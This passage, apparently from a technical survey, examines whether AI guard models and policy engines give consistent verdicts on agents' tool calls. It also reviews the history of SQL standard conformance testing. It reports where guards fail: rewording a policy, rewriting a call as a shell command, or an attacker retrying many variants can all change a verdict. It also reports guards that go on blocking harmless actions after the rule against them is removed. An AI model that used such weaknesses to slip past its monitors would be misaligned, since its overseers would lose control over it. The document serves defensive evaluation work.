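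Zheng and colleagues did not load the same policy into all seven gateways, so their figures don't show whether the gateways' verdicts agree. The figures do show why a conformance test with fixed calls can't predict the rate of harm. Two gateways may return the same verdict on every test call while one leads the agent to propose far more dangerous calls.

### Several routes to the same effect

An agent that controls a computer can often do the same thing in several ways, for instance by clicking a button or by running a command. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a protocol that translates each request into a common description of its effect, such as giving a person access to a file, and applies one policy to that description. Each approval covers only one way of carrying out the action. The protocol checks the request again just before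 the action takes effect, in case something has changed.

The test covered 12 kinds of effect through five interfaces, for 60 routes in total. All 1,732 scenarios gave the intended result in both implementations. The system also rejected all 720 deliberately faulty translations, such as those with a required field missing. The translators accept only requests that arrive as labelled fields, so the experiment did not test the harder job of working out what a free-form command would do.

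Zhu and Wang then removed parts of the protocol to see what each contributed. A check at only the graphical interface classified 33.3% of the scenarios correctly. One shared policy for all the interfaces raised this to 83.1%, which left 292 scenarios misclassified. After approval, the agent switched routes in 96 of these, and the target or its state changed in another 96. The remaining 100 scenarios combined steps that were harmless separately, such as reading a confidential document through one interface and sending it out through another.

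The percentages depend on how many scenarios of each type the researchers wrote, and they have kept the code and data private. The types of error are still useful for building a test suite, because tests of single calls can't reveal them. For the email agent, a test could have the agent open a confidential file on the desktop and then attach it to a message through the mail tool. The decision point should deny the attachment, and the test would fail on any host that did not report the earlier file access to the decision point.

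## Measurements of language models applying the same written policy

Zhu and Wang's protocol and the other enforcement engines described so far each follow a fixed procedure. A guard model applies rules written in ordinary prose, such as "Do not send customer information outside the company", and two guard models can disagree even about a complete and correctly typed request. Researchers have measured this kind of disagreement many times, though often in models that grade papers or moderate posts rather than block an agent's tool calls.

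### What can change a guard model's verdict

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, developers supply their own policy each time they use the model, and the model writes out its reasoning about the policy before labeling a message. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes software that runs the model by putting the policy in the system message (the standing instructions at the start of a prompt) and adding an instruction to end the reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". For the email rule, a host could send the policy with a description of the `send_email` call and block the email if the reply ends in "VIOLATION".

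Each part of this arrangement belongs to the engine, because changing it can change the verdict. OpenAI's model card *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* warns that the model doesn't work correctly outside one particular prompt format. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) lists three settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

The effect of such settings depends on the policy. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations and asked which rules of a policy each one broke. Raising GPT-5.5 from low to very high reasoning effort made little difference when the rules were independent. It added 5.5 points to the model's score when the policy had exceptions and conditions, and 14.5 points when the policy also used invented concepts.

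For the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, how the rules were presented mattered more. On policies with exceptions, the model named exactly the right set of broken rules in 2.0% of cases when given the whole policy, and in 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already gathered. Naming every broken rule is harder than giving a yes or no, and newer guards do better. On a different benchmark, *AdaGuard* (2026) reports 88.4% accuracy on the yes-or-no question for policies of 51 to 100 rules, and 77.2% for the exact set.

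Verdicts can also vary by chance, because a language model writes its answer by sampling from the probable next words. A setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most probable word. Setting the temperature to zero should remove chance, but a hosted model can still give different verdicts on the same prompt. Some guards return a score instead of a verdict, and the host blocks any action whose score reaches a threshold. Two hosts that use the same model with different thresholds will disagree about every action that scores between the two thresholds.

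The code that reads the reply can matter even more. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether 160 requests were authorised and required a structured reply with findings and evidence. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of the requests because its replies had the wrong format. Each failure blocked the request, so a count of blocked requests would have included denials the model never made. Forcing the output into the right format, with the same prompt, made every decision usable and revealed the model's actual mistakes, including up to six forbidden requests that it allowed in a single run.

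A well-formed reply can also contradict itself. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guards whose written reasoning identifies a request as harmful but whose label is "safe", and guards that make the opposite mistake. An auditor who reads the reasoning and a host that uses only the label would then reach different decisions.

Finally, the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, take the place of an ordinary engine's source code. A programmer can read the changes between two versions of OPA and work out which policies they affect, but nobody can yet do that reliably with two sets of weights.

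### The same policy in other words

A conventional engine gives the same verdict if the author rewrites a comment or moves a Cedar policy to the end of the file. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether language models are as stable. They had four small, inexpensive models judge records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Another model rewrote the policy in ways that should preserve its meaning, by rearranging sentences, replacing words with synonyms, or moving exceptions from the rules they qualify to a section at the front. Three people checked the rewrites for changes in scope, exceptions, burden of proof and three other aspects, and a rewrite counted as equivalent only if none of them found a change.

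The researchers also ran each original prompt three times at temperature zero. They called the rate of disagreement between these identical runs jitter, and subtracted it from the rate at which verdicts changed after a rewrite. As a control, they swapped a strict policy for a lenient one, which ought to change verdicts.

| Judge | Jitter | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Extra changes, all three rewrites | Changes, strict to lenient |
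|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol (large model, added later) | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The judges respond to what the policy means, since all but one of the changes in the last column went from unsafe to safe. But the small models also respond to where an exception appears in the policy. Even irrelevant additions such as version tags and audit dates changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, although jitter may account for much of GPT-5.4-mini's 10.5%. An operator who updates only the version line of a prose policy may therefore change some decisions.

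Pairs of judges given identical cases agreed on 63% to 88% of verdicts. Agreement on everyday traffic is probably higher, because the researchers deliberately made half of their main sample ambiguous, while only about 10% of the source benchmark is ambiguous. The verdicts that changed after a rewrite hardly overlapped between models, so a company can't assume that a wording it tested on one guard will be safe with another. Rewording affected GPT-5.4-mini the least of the four small models under the main policy and the most under a second policy.

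The large model, GPT-5.6-sol, changed its verdict no more often after a rewrite than on a plain rerun, which suggests that better models may largely solve this problem. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases with equivalent wordings. But those changes may all be jitter, which this part of the score doesn't subtract.

A judge can also be stable without being accurate. In one of the paper's examples, an agent correctly refuses a plainly illegal request. A judge calls the refusal unsafe on every run with the original policy, but safe once the exceptions move to the front. The second verdict seems correct, so a judge that gave the same verdict after the reordering would still have been wrong.

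### A policy of 177 rules

Weng and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to policies with hundreds of clauses. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy closer to that size, with 177 rules for moderating the social network Bluesky. The rules consist of 11 definitions of labels such as "rude" or "threat", 88 rules on principles, and 78 detailed rules on what falls under each label. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' detailed rules, so the researchers substituted those of Hive, a service that automatically labels some Bluesky posts.

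The researchers ran several models on 4,000 posts they had labelled themselves. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, usually chose the same label. Their agreement was lowest on the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, at 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. False alarms varied more between models. In a random sample of posts, 55% of those Gemini 3.5 flagged were unsafe according to the human labels, compared with 31% for GPT-5.6 with the same policy.

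The researchers also asked Gemma and Qwen to cite the rules behind their decisions on the moderated posts. Of the rules, 40.1% were never cited by either model. Many of these may not have applied to any of the posts, in which case the high agreement is not evidence that the models would apply them the same way.

When Gemma and Qwen disagreed about whether a post was "rude" or safe, Gemma tended to cite the policy's definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the policy's exceptions to it. In XACML, a combining algorithm would resolve this conflict, but a prose policy often has no equivalent.

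Two of the researchers then reviewed the cases on which Gemma and Qwen disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, another scale that corrects for chance, was only 0.27 on which model had made the better decision and 0.25 on which had better support in the policy. In the original labelling of all 4,000 posts, two researchers had reached 0.813, so people could apply the policy consistently to most posts.

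Some of the disputes had a fairly clear answer. Where Gemma labelled a post "sexual" and Qwen labelled it "porn", the reviewers preferred Gemma's label in 89% of cases, which suggests that Qwen was misreading the policy. In the disputes between "rude" and "safe", they agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. A better model might fix the mistakes about pornography, but the policy's authors would have to settle what counts as rude. (Professional moderators might have agreed more often, as they have more practice than the researchers.)

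### Deleting the rule that an action breaks

Two guards can agree without using the policy at all, because their training has taught both to classify similar content as harmful. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested for this in *LPG* by deleting only the rules that an unsafe example breaks. The remaining policy permits the example, so a guard that follows the policy should change its verdict to safe. For the email rule, the equivalent test would delete the ban on outside mail and check whether the guard still blocks the message to the customer.

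Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% with reasoning switched on. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers trained specifically to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. When Li and colleagues shuffled the order of the rules, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%.

The researchers were promoting their own guard model, so they had an interest in finding weaknesses in others, and they tested only small models. But the test is simple and anyone can repeat it. It shows guards continuing to block actions after the rule against them has been removed. These errors are on the side of caution, but they mean that an operator can't reliably change what the agent may do by editing the policy file. A guard that relies on its training may also miss a prohibition that its training never covered. In *SafePyramid*, where invented concepts prevent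 such reliance, GPT-5.5 identified the exact set of broken rules in only 12.9% of cases.

### One action written in two ways

Coding agents often act through a general tool that runs whatever command or code it receives. The guard then gets a line of text such as `send_email --to customer@example.com` instead of labelled fields for a recipient and a message. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) measured how much this difference affects guards' verdicts. A program rewrote 1,938 agent actions from two benchmarks as Python calls and as shell commands, then converted each version back to check that the tool and its arguments were unchanged. Only the written form differed, so the correct verdict for each action stayed the same.

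The table gives the share of harmless actions that seven of the guards blocked on AgentDojo, one of the two benchmarks.

| Guard | Blocked, labelled fields | Rise with a shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | 47.1 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | 29.8 points |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | 26.8 points |
| TS-Guard | 8% | 21.2 points |
| StepGuard | 4% | 0.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 2.5 points |
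| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 points |

The top five are specialised guards for agents, and all except StepGuard became far less usable. TS-Guard newly blocked 196 of 868 harmless actions. Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent normally judge whole plans or histories, so the test may be somewhat unfair to them, but TS-Guard is designed for single steps like these. With only five specialised guards in the test, the researchers can't say why StepGuard was the exception.

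Demirkiran and Ernstberger also removed the agent's own explanation of its actions. The share of AgentDoG's verdicts that changed was 12.5 percentage points higher than after a trivial edit that added a space. The same guard model can therefore return different verdicts depending on whether the host passes it the explanation.

For the rewritten actions, a parser of about forty lines restores the labelled fields and eliminates the problem. Parsing won't work for arbitrary code, where a program may assemble the recipient's address from several pieces. Where it does work, the host should do the parsing, but a test suite that uses only labelled fields will never reveal that the host needs a parser.

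### Where the correct answers come from

A conformance suite has to state the right verdict for every case. Software testers call the difficulty of determining that verdict the oracle problem. When the policy is in a formal language, an existing engine can supply the verdicts. Jing and colleagues gave models 1,215 requests with policies in Cedar and OpenFGA (another authorisation system) and compared the models' decisions with the engines'. Qwen3.5-27B was right in 99.1% of cases, gpt-oss-safeguard in 84.2% and Qwen3.5-9B in 69.4%. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one request, letting a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it.

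People have to label the cases for prose policies, and they can do this well when the cases are short and carefully written. Three security experts independently labelled the 200 prose cases that Jing and colleagues had written, and all three agreed on 186. After discussing the other 14, they changed the majority label on three.

A judge's agreement with itself is poor evidence that its verdicts are correct. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated customer service conversations. A language model judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of them, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which checks the final state of the database, on only 56.2%. In 11 conversations that people had reviewed, the agent made a change the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed at least ten of the 11. A simple program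 caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was due with whether one had happened, though it had the advantage of using the benchmark's data on which conversations called for a change.

A benchmark's published answers can be wrong too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks that test the application of written rules. One of them, PolicyGuardBench, which asks whether an agent's recorded actions break a policy, contained 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels. The stricter version of its test set still had 60 such groups, so any judge that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of that version's 11,545 labels. Some labels may be mistaken, or the summaries of the agents' actions may omit the detail that made two cases different.

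The scoring software also had faults. One program deleted the decimal point from tax amounts, so it read a correct answer of $259,487.13 as almost $26 million and rejected it. Another checked for a gap of at most 24 hours between appointments when the task allowed only one hour. A vendor's engine could follow the policy and still fail tests like these.

### What to do with ambiguous cases

Suppose the policy forbids agents from sharing customer information with outsiders, and an agent is about to tell a customer that their own case is ready. It is unclear whether the customer counts as an outsider, and a test suite can handle such a case in three ways.

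Zhang and colleagues removed cases from *SafePyramid* when reviewers disagreed with the label or found the rule ambiguous. That makes sense for ranking models, because a model shouldn't lose points on a question that has no right answer. In a conformance suite, it would remove the cases on which two engines are most likely to differ, and the score would look better than the results an operator gets in practice.

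Conformance suites can accept a range of answers. The benchmark used in Weng and colleagues' main experiment has both a strict and a lenient human label for each case, and a suite could accept either, or accept "escalate" as well. C treats unspecified behavior this way, and the approach suits rules that deliberately leave room for judgment, but a guard that answers at random would pass. A better version would require each vendor to document which reading its guard follows, then test whether the guard keeps to that reading when the wording changes.

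Or they can send the case back to the policy's author. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to the way legislators and agencies revise unclear law, and describes a process that rewrites rules until models interpret them more consistently. The first results were promising. The paper also tries a method based on what courts do, giving the model principles of interpretation along with the rule.

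The third option seems the best default. Only the organisation knows whether it meant "outsiders" to include customers, and adding one sentence to the policy would settle the question for every engine. But this takes time, and long policies will keep producing new questions. Accepting a range of answers is reasonable when the policy's author wants to leave discretion. Dropping a case is justified when the record lacks a fact that the decision depends on, as may be true of some conflicting cases in PolicyGuardBench. The published suite should then include the number of dropped cases and the reasons for dropping them.

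### How many tests are enough

Even with perfect labels, agreement between guards is easy to misread. If two guards are each right in 95% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent, they agree in 90.5% of cases. Both are right in 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95) and both are wrong in 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). A buyer who required 95% agreement would probably reject them despite their accuracy. If their errors aren't independent, they could agree in anywhere from 90% of cases, when they never err together, to 100%, when they always do.

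The reverse calculation, from disagreement to error, is more useful. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question with one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. The least similar pair in Weng and colleagues' study disagreed on 37% of cases, so their error rates must add up to at least 37%, and the less accurate judge must have been wrong in at least 18.5% of cases. For the pair that agreed on 88%, that minimum is 6%. High agreement does not set a maximum on error rates, because the judges may make the same errors.

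To show that a guard's error rate is low, a tester needs labelled cases. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 299 tests. A guard that passes 299 such tests without a failure therefore has an error rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. If the tester allows one failure, the same result takes 473 tests. Showing an error rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 tests without a failure.

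These numbers are small enough to be practical, but they are easy to misuse:

- **Rare violations.** Only 2.7% of Majumdar and colleagues' random posts were unsafe, so 299 such posts would include about eight violations. A guard could pass nearly all the tests by allowing everything. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of violations, a tester needs 299 violations, or about 11,000 random posts. Showing that it blocks fewer than 1% of harmless actions takes another 299 harmless ones.
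- **Related cases.** Jing and colleagues wrote four versions of each scenario, and a guard that misunderstands the scenario may fail several of them together. They therefore keep the versions grouped in their statistics. Likewise, 299 rewordings of the customer email are much weaker evidence than 299 unrelated actions.
- **Wrong labels.** At least 0.53% of the labels in PolicyGuardBench's stricter test set must contradict any consistent judge. Even the best possible judge would have only about one chance in five of getting through 299 randomly chosen cases without a recorded failure.

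### Why the result expires

The 1% bound applies to actions drawn from the same source as the test cases. If TS-Guard had been certified on actions written as labelled fields, the bound would not cover actions written as shell commands, where it blocks 29% of harmless ones. Real traffic also changes over time. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes how a safety classifier's verdicts get worse as people use a system in new ways and attackers adapt to it.

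Attackers are a particular problem because they don't choose their inputs at random. Suppose a guard misses 1% of attacks and an attacker tries 100 different versions of one. If the guard's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is 63%. An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably do better.

The bound also stops applying when the model changes, because the tests were run on the old weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) used the same prompt to score research proposals with three open models and then with their successors. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. One new model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a specific explanation for each. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that the share of conference papers a model would accept fell by 52 percentage points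 between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between two versions of Gemini.

New versions aren't always stricter, so an update can let more through as well as block too much. Zhang and Yang's Qwen model became more lenient, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that all five version changes it examined altered the severity of the marks, in no consistent direction. The shifts may well be smaller in a guard that blocks tool calls, because many of its cases are clearer than those in grading essays and papers, but an operator still has to measure them.

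The same applies to changes around the model. *SOCpilot* (2026), which tested how models from several providers follow a policy for responding to security incidents, treats the system as a new object of evaluation whenever the policy file, prompt template, provider endpoint or model changes. This makes certification awkward, as it is for any product that changes often.

Retesting can take fairly little work. *RADE* (2026) proposes running every update on a fixed set of old cases and a fresh set of new ones, and recording the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions. Reviewers can then check the changed outcomes, which aren't necessarily errors. Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 calls on cases with known quality, which is enough to detect a model that can no longer tell good proposals from bad but too few to renew the 1% bound, since 200 independent tests without a failure only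 show that the error rate is below about 1.5%.

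## The record of SQL: one standard, many dialects

Programs use SQL to query and change relational databases, which store data in tables. SQL became an American standard in 1986, and the United States government tested products against the standard for several years. The same short query can still return different rows in two leading databases, even though database engines, unlike guard models, follow fixed procedures, and their makers have had forty years to agree on them.

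SQL products came before the SQL standard. Gorman (2001), the long-serving secretary of the American committee that wrote the standard, recounts its history in *Is SQL a Real Standard Anymore?* The committee started from an IBM specification and expanded it for two years. In 1984 it cut much of it so that as many companies as possible could implement what was left.

### Defined, dependent and optional

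The SQL standard has two terms for choices it leaves to vendors, according to a draft by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23 (2011), a working group on weaknesses in programming languages. Vendors must document their choices for implementation-defined behavior, as in C, but need not do so for implementation-dependent behavior, which is close to what C calls unspecified.

The order of rows is implementation-dependent unless the query specifies one. Zhong and Rigger (2024), in *Understanding and Reusing Test Suites Across Database Systems*, give an example from the database DuckDB. Their query lists the number 1, then 2 to 99, then 999, and limits the result to five rows. DuckDB's command-line program returned 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, while its Python interface returned 1, 999, 2, 3, 4. Since the query doesn't specify an order, programmers shouldn't rely on either result.

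Products can also conform and still differ because so much of the standard is optional. The 1992 edition had three levels (Entry, Intermediate and Full), and PostgreSQL's documentation says most products claimed only the lowest, partly because the higher levels conflicted with their existing behavior. Since 1999 the standard has had a mandatory Core and a long list of optional features, so two products could implement all of Core and have no optional feature in common. The 2023 edition runs to more than 4,300 pages, according to Modern SQL's *SQL Conformance Levels*. PostgreSQL meets at least 170 of that edition's 177 mandatory features.

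The SQL standard is well ahead of Microsoft's Policy Engine draft in identifying where implementations may differ. ISO (2023) provides for annexes that list the implementation-defined and implementation-dependent elements, so an author who wants portable code can look up what to avoid.

### The same expression in four databases

These results use default settings. NULL is SQL's marker for a missing value, and most comparisons with NULL give a third truth value, "unknown".

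| Expression | PostgreSQL | Oracle | MySQL | SQLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `5 / 2` | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| `1 / 0` | error | error | NULL | NULL |
| `'a' <> ''` (is "a" different from an empty text?) | true | unknown | true | true |
| `'Admin' = 'admin'` | false | false | true | false |
| Position of NULL in an ascending sort | last | last | first | first |

The standard allows three of these differences. Each vendor can choose how many decimal places a quotient has, how text compares by default, and whether NULL sorts high or low. The other two rows contain violations, because the standard requires that division by zero cause an error and that an empty string not be treated as NULL.

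Oracle treats the empty string as NULL, which Guagliardo and Libkin (2018), in *How standard is the SQL Standard?*, call astonishing. In Oracle, a query for every row of a table where "a" differs from the empty string returns nothing, however many rows the table has. They also describe a long transaction that fails because one step produced an empty string for a column that must not be NULL.

Results also depend on a server's settings. In MySQL's strict mode, division by zero causes an error only in statements that change data. The same expression in a query still returns NULL, so even a single correctly configured server handles it in two ways.

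SQL engines differ on whether NULL sorts before or after other values, which can change the result when a program keeps only the first row. Suppose an administrator looks for the most neglected account by sorting on last login date, oldest first, and taking the top result. SQLite puts NULL first, so it returns an account that nobody has ever used, whose date is NULL. PostgreSQL returns the account with the oldest actual date because it sorts NULL as larger than any other value, according to 2ndQuadrant's copy of the PostgreSQL manual. An author can avoid the problem in both engines by writing `NULLS FIRST` or `NULLS LAST`.

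Products also differ in what their "serializable" setting guarantees. It is supposed to ensure that transactions running at the same time have the same effect as if they had run one after another. Suppose a company must always have at least one administrator and currently has two. Two sessions running at the same time each count two administrators and remove a different one. If the sessions had run in turn, the second would have found only one administrator and stopped. PostgreSQL detects the conflict and cancels one session. Oracle gives each session a fixed snapshot of the data and raises an error only if both change the same row, so both removals succeed and the company has no administrator. The standard makes serializable the default, but PostgreSQL and Oracle both default to a weaker level.

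### A rule that spares the administrator

Suppose a clean-up program deletes every account on a test server except the administrator's:

```
DELETE FROM accounts WHERE name <> 'admin';
```

| Name in the table | PostgreSQL | Oracle | MySQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| alice | deletes | deletes | deletes |
| admin | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Admin | deletes | deletes | keeps |
| ádmin | deletes | deletes | keeps |
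| empty text | deletes | keeps | deletes |
| NULL | keeps | keeps | keeps |

MySQL's default comparison ignores capitals and accents, so a rule that protects "admin" also protects "Admin" and "ádmin". If the login page also ignores capitals and the administrator registered as "Admin", the program works in MySQL but deletes the administrator in PostgreSQL. MySQL's behavior is less safe in a rule that grants extra rights `WHERE name = 'admin'`, because it would also grant them to "ádmin".

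Every dialect keeps the account without a name, because SQL deletes a row only if the condition is true, and here it is unknown. Writing `NOT (name = 'admin')` gives the same result, since negating unknown still gives unknown. In Rego, the two wordings give different results. Keeping the row is the safe result here only because the statement deletes rows. If the same condition selected accounts for a security review, the account without a name would not be reviewed.

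Other rewordings do change the result, even within one database. *A Formal Semantics of SQL Queries, Its Validation, and Applications* (Guagliardo and Libkin, 2017) compares three ways to find the values in one table that are absent from another. The first table contains 1 and NULL, and the second contains only NULL. Under the standard, the `NOT IN` query correctly returns nothing, the `NOT EXISTS` query correctly returns both values, and the `EXCEPT` query correctly returns 1.

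This can produce different results in different dialects. Suppose the author also wants to spare accounts with an empty name, and changes the condition to `name NOT IN ('admin', '')`. PostgreSQL still deletes alice, but Oracle treats the empty string as NULL, so the condition is never true and the program deletes nobody.

### Official testing and how it ended

The American government had a strong reason to want interchangeable databases, because it bought so many of them. Its first SQL standard, Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 127, dates from March 1987, according to *Database Language SQL* (1990), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *User's Guide for the SQL Test Suite, Version 6.0* (Plater, Gallagher and colleagues, 1996) dates the release of NIST's first SQL tests to August 1988 and the opening of its formal testing service to April 1990. NIST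 issued certificates to products that passed every required test and published the results in a list of validated products.

Federal agencies had to buy conforming products unless the agency head approved a waiver. The 1993 revision, FIPS 127-2, also advised agencies on how far to trust a certificate. For a large purchase, NIST's *Database Language SQL* (1993) suggested that the vendor might have to pass the conformance tests with the same settings it used in its speed tests. This would stop a vendor from winning on speed with a configuration that had not passed.

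That was a real risk, because the tests allowed a good deal of adjustment. With the testing laboratory's approval, vendors could edit them to fit implementation-defined choices, such as the precision of certain numbers. They could also switch on a standard-compliant mode. Plater and colleagues thought it "very desirable" for the required behavior to be the default but didn't insist on it, so a certificate could apply to a mode that a customer never turned on.

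To test transactions, the suite ran pairs of programs at the same time. If both programs froze for 15 minutes at a point where the testers expected a deadlock (each waiting for the other), the pair passed. The standard requires serializable results only from statements that the database completes, so a database that completes none doesn't violate it.

The larger limitation was that FIPS 127-2 required only Entry SQL, which lacked dates, variable-length text and outer joins, all of which ordinary business programs need. Entry SQL also required every text constant to contain at least one character, so tests at that level could not write `''` to check how Oracle treated empty text. NIST did add tests for Intermediate SQL, some donated by British and Greek partners with European funding, but it did not finish that version until 31 December 1996.

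By then NIST had decided to stop testing. GCN's *NIST draws fire to plans to halt testing* (1996), a report in a government computing trade paper, describes an agency with a tight budget that wanted to work on newer technologies. Vendors were already paying for their tests. Gorman, whose consulting clients included many smaller companies, objected that someone in government should do the testing. He estimated that agencies would have to spend about $1.2 million to build 300 tests of their own.

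NIST officially ended its SQL validation service on July 1, 1997. Its *Notice of Termination of Validation Services for Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (1997) explains that the agency would develop tests for emerging technologies and leave test services to others. Plater and colleagues had told agencies to keep requiring validated products, saying that private services would take over. In 2001 Gorman could find no such service for SQL. The government withdrew FIPS 127-2 in February 2005. *Announcing Approval of Withdrawal of Seventeen (17) Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2005) gives reasons only for the group as a whole, including that some standards were out of date and some duplicated industry standards.

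### Did the dialects drift apart afterwards?

Gorman is sure they did. In 1996 he had predicted fewer vendors, higher prices and more proprietary features, and five years later he checked. Many vendors had left the standards committee, though he admits he can't attribute this to the end of testing. He found no usable price records. His best evidence is a survey from early 2001, in which most vendors were adding features from the 1999 standard but the vast majority did not intend to follow the standard's version of them.

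No comparable survey exists from the years of testing, so this one can't show a change. Other things changed at the same time. The 1999 standard was much larger, and Gorman himself thinks its Core was too big for all but two or three vendors. SQLite and DuckDB did not exist in 1997, so comparing today's databases with those of 1995 would partly mean comparing different products.

Products also differed from one another while testing lasted. *Security Issues in the Database Language SQL* (Polk and Bassham, 1993), written at NIST itself, noted that the standard left many areas unspecified. The tests probably held vendors to a common Entry level, and losing them probably removed some pressure to follow the standard on newer features. But nobody appears to have run the same queries on the same products before and after testing ended, which would be needed to show this.

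The tests were probably worth their cost. Gorman cites a study commissioned by NIST that found that a program costing about $600,000 saved about $35 million. The savings were a reason to keep the tests, but they don't show that the tests would have prevented today's dialects.

FIPS SQL required products to include a "flagger", which warned programmers when a statement went beyond the standard. The feature remained in the standard's Core, but the PostgreSQL 13 documentation still listed it as unsupported. The idea is worth reviving for policy engines, which could warn policy authors when a rule depends on a choice that the specification leaves open.

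### Running one database's tests on another

Zhong and Rigger measured the current differences between SQL dialects by running the test suites of SQLite, DuckDB and PostgreSQL on each other's databases and on MySQL. The work took one of them a year, largely because the suites use different formats and special commands.

| Test suite | Statements of a standard type | Tests passed on other databases | Failures due to a difference in meaning |
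|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 99.8% | over 98% on each | 87.1% |
| DuckDB | 76.1% | 45.2% on average | 5.9% |
| PostgreSQL | 68.9% | 28.1% on average | 0.9% |

The low figures don't show that the databases disagree about most queries. Developers write tests for their own database's special features, and most of these tests fail with an error on other databases. One failed step can also cause later tests to fail. Even on PostgreSQL itself, about 11% of the PostgreSQL tests that ran failed in the researchers' setup, mainly because it differed from the developers' own.

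The high figure for SQLite's suite also needs careful interpretation, because a pass rate depends partly on which differences between databases the test writers already knew about. The suite skipped or replaced some tests on particular databases. For MySQL, it replaced `/` with `DIV`, MySQL's operator for whole-number division, and none of MySQL's failures came from a difference in meaning. DuckDB's `/` also gives decimals, but the suite had no such exceptions for DuckDB, which failed about 104,000 tests because of that one operator.

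Most failures in SQLite's suite gave a wrong result without raising an error. These silent differences worry Zhong and Rigger most, and they should worry anyone who moves a guardrail between engines. Operators will notice at once if a policy fails to load, but they may not notice for months if it loads and means something else.

Despite the low pass rates, the exercise exposed three crashes and three cases in which a database hung or ran far too long. One of DuckDB's tests crashed MySQL's server, a bug serious enough to be listed in the public register of security flaws. Makers of policy engines could exchange tests in the same way without waiting for a common suite.

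### A mathematical definition of the core

SQL's standard is written in ordinary English, which Guagliardo and Libkin consider too ambiguous to settle disputes. In 2017 they published a mathematical definition of basic queries, including how they handle NULL. To check it, they generated 100,000 random queries, each with its own small database, and compared the definition's results with those of PostgreSQL and Oracle. Every result matched once they had written a slightly different version of the definition for each product.

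The main adjustment concerned `*`, which means "all columns". Take this query, in which the inner part produces two columns with the same name:

```
SELECT * FROM (SELECT R.A, R.A FROM R) AS T
```

PostgreSQL runs the query, while Oracle rejects it because the name is ambiguous. Oracle accepts the same query inside an `EXISTS` test, which checks only whether any rows exist. Oracle is following the standard, which gives `*` a different meaning inside `EXISTS`. MySQL rejects the query in both places. Guagliardo and Libkin think PostgreSQL's rule is the most reasonable, though it departs from the standard.

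So the dialects can share a precise core with a few switches for known differences. But the random queries used only whole numbers, without arithmetic or sorting, so none of the five differences in the table of expressions could have come up. As in the tests of Cedar, the hard part is probably the data, not the logic that combines conditions.

Leaving out awkward cases can also produce false confidence. According to *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020), most earlier computer-checked work on SQL ignored NULL and so proved some queries equivalent that real databases treat differently. A proof that two policies are equivalent should therefore cover missing fields.

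### Why users put up with it

The differences cause most users little trouble day to day, because a company usually picks one database for an application, and its programmers test on that database and learn how it behaves. The differences become a problem when the company wants to switch databases, which can be so expensive that it stays with the one it has.

Extensions are often worth the lock-in they bring. Gorman, a fierce critic of lock-in, gives an example in which 50 staff cost $90 million over twelve years. A database feature that saved a quarter of their time would be worth $22.5 million and add $600,000 in database charges. He concludes that refusing the feature would be "a bad decision indeed". Even FIPS 127-2 allowed nonstandard features where the standard ones could not reasonably do the job.

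Vendors sometimes choose to differ. When Zhong and Rigger reported that DuckDB orders certain groups of values containing NULL differently from PostgreSQL, DuckDB's developers discussed it and decided to keep their version. DuckDB otherwise tries to match PostgreSQL in part, which helps somewhat. Translation tools also help, and Zhong and Rigger expect language models to convert much of the syntax, but they think people must still check the differences in meaning.

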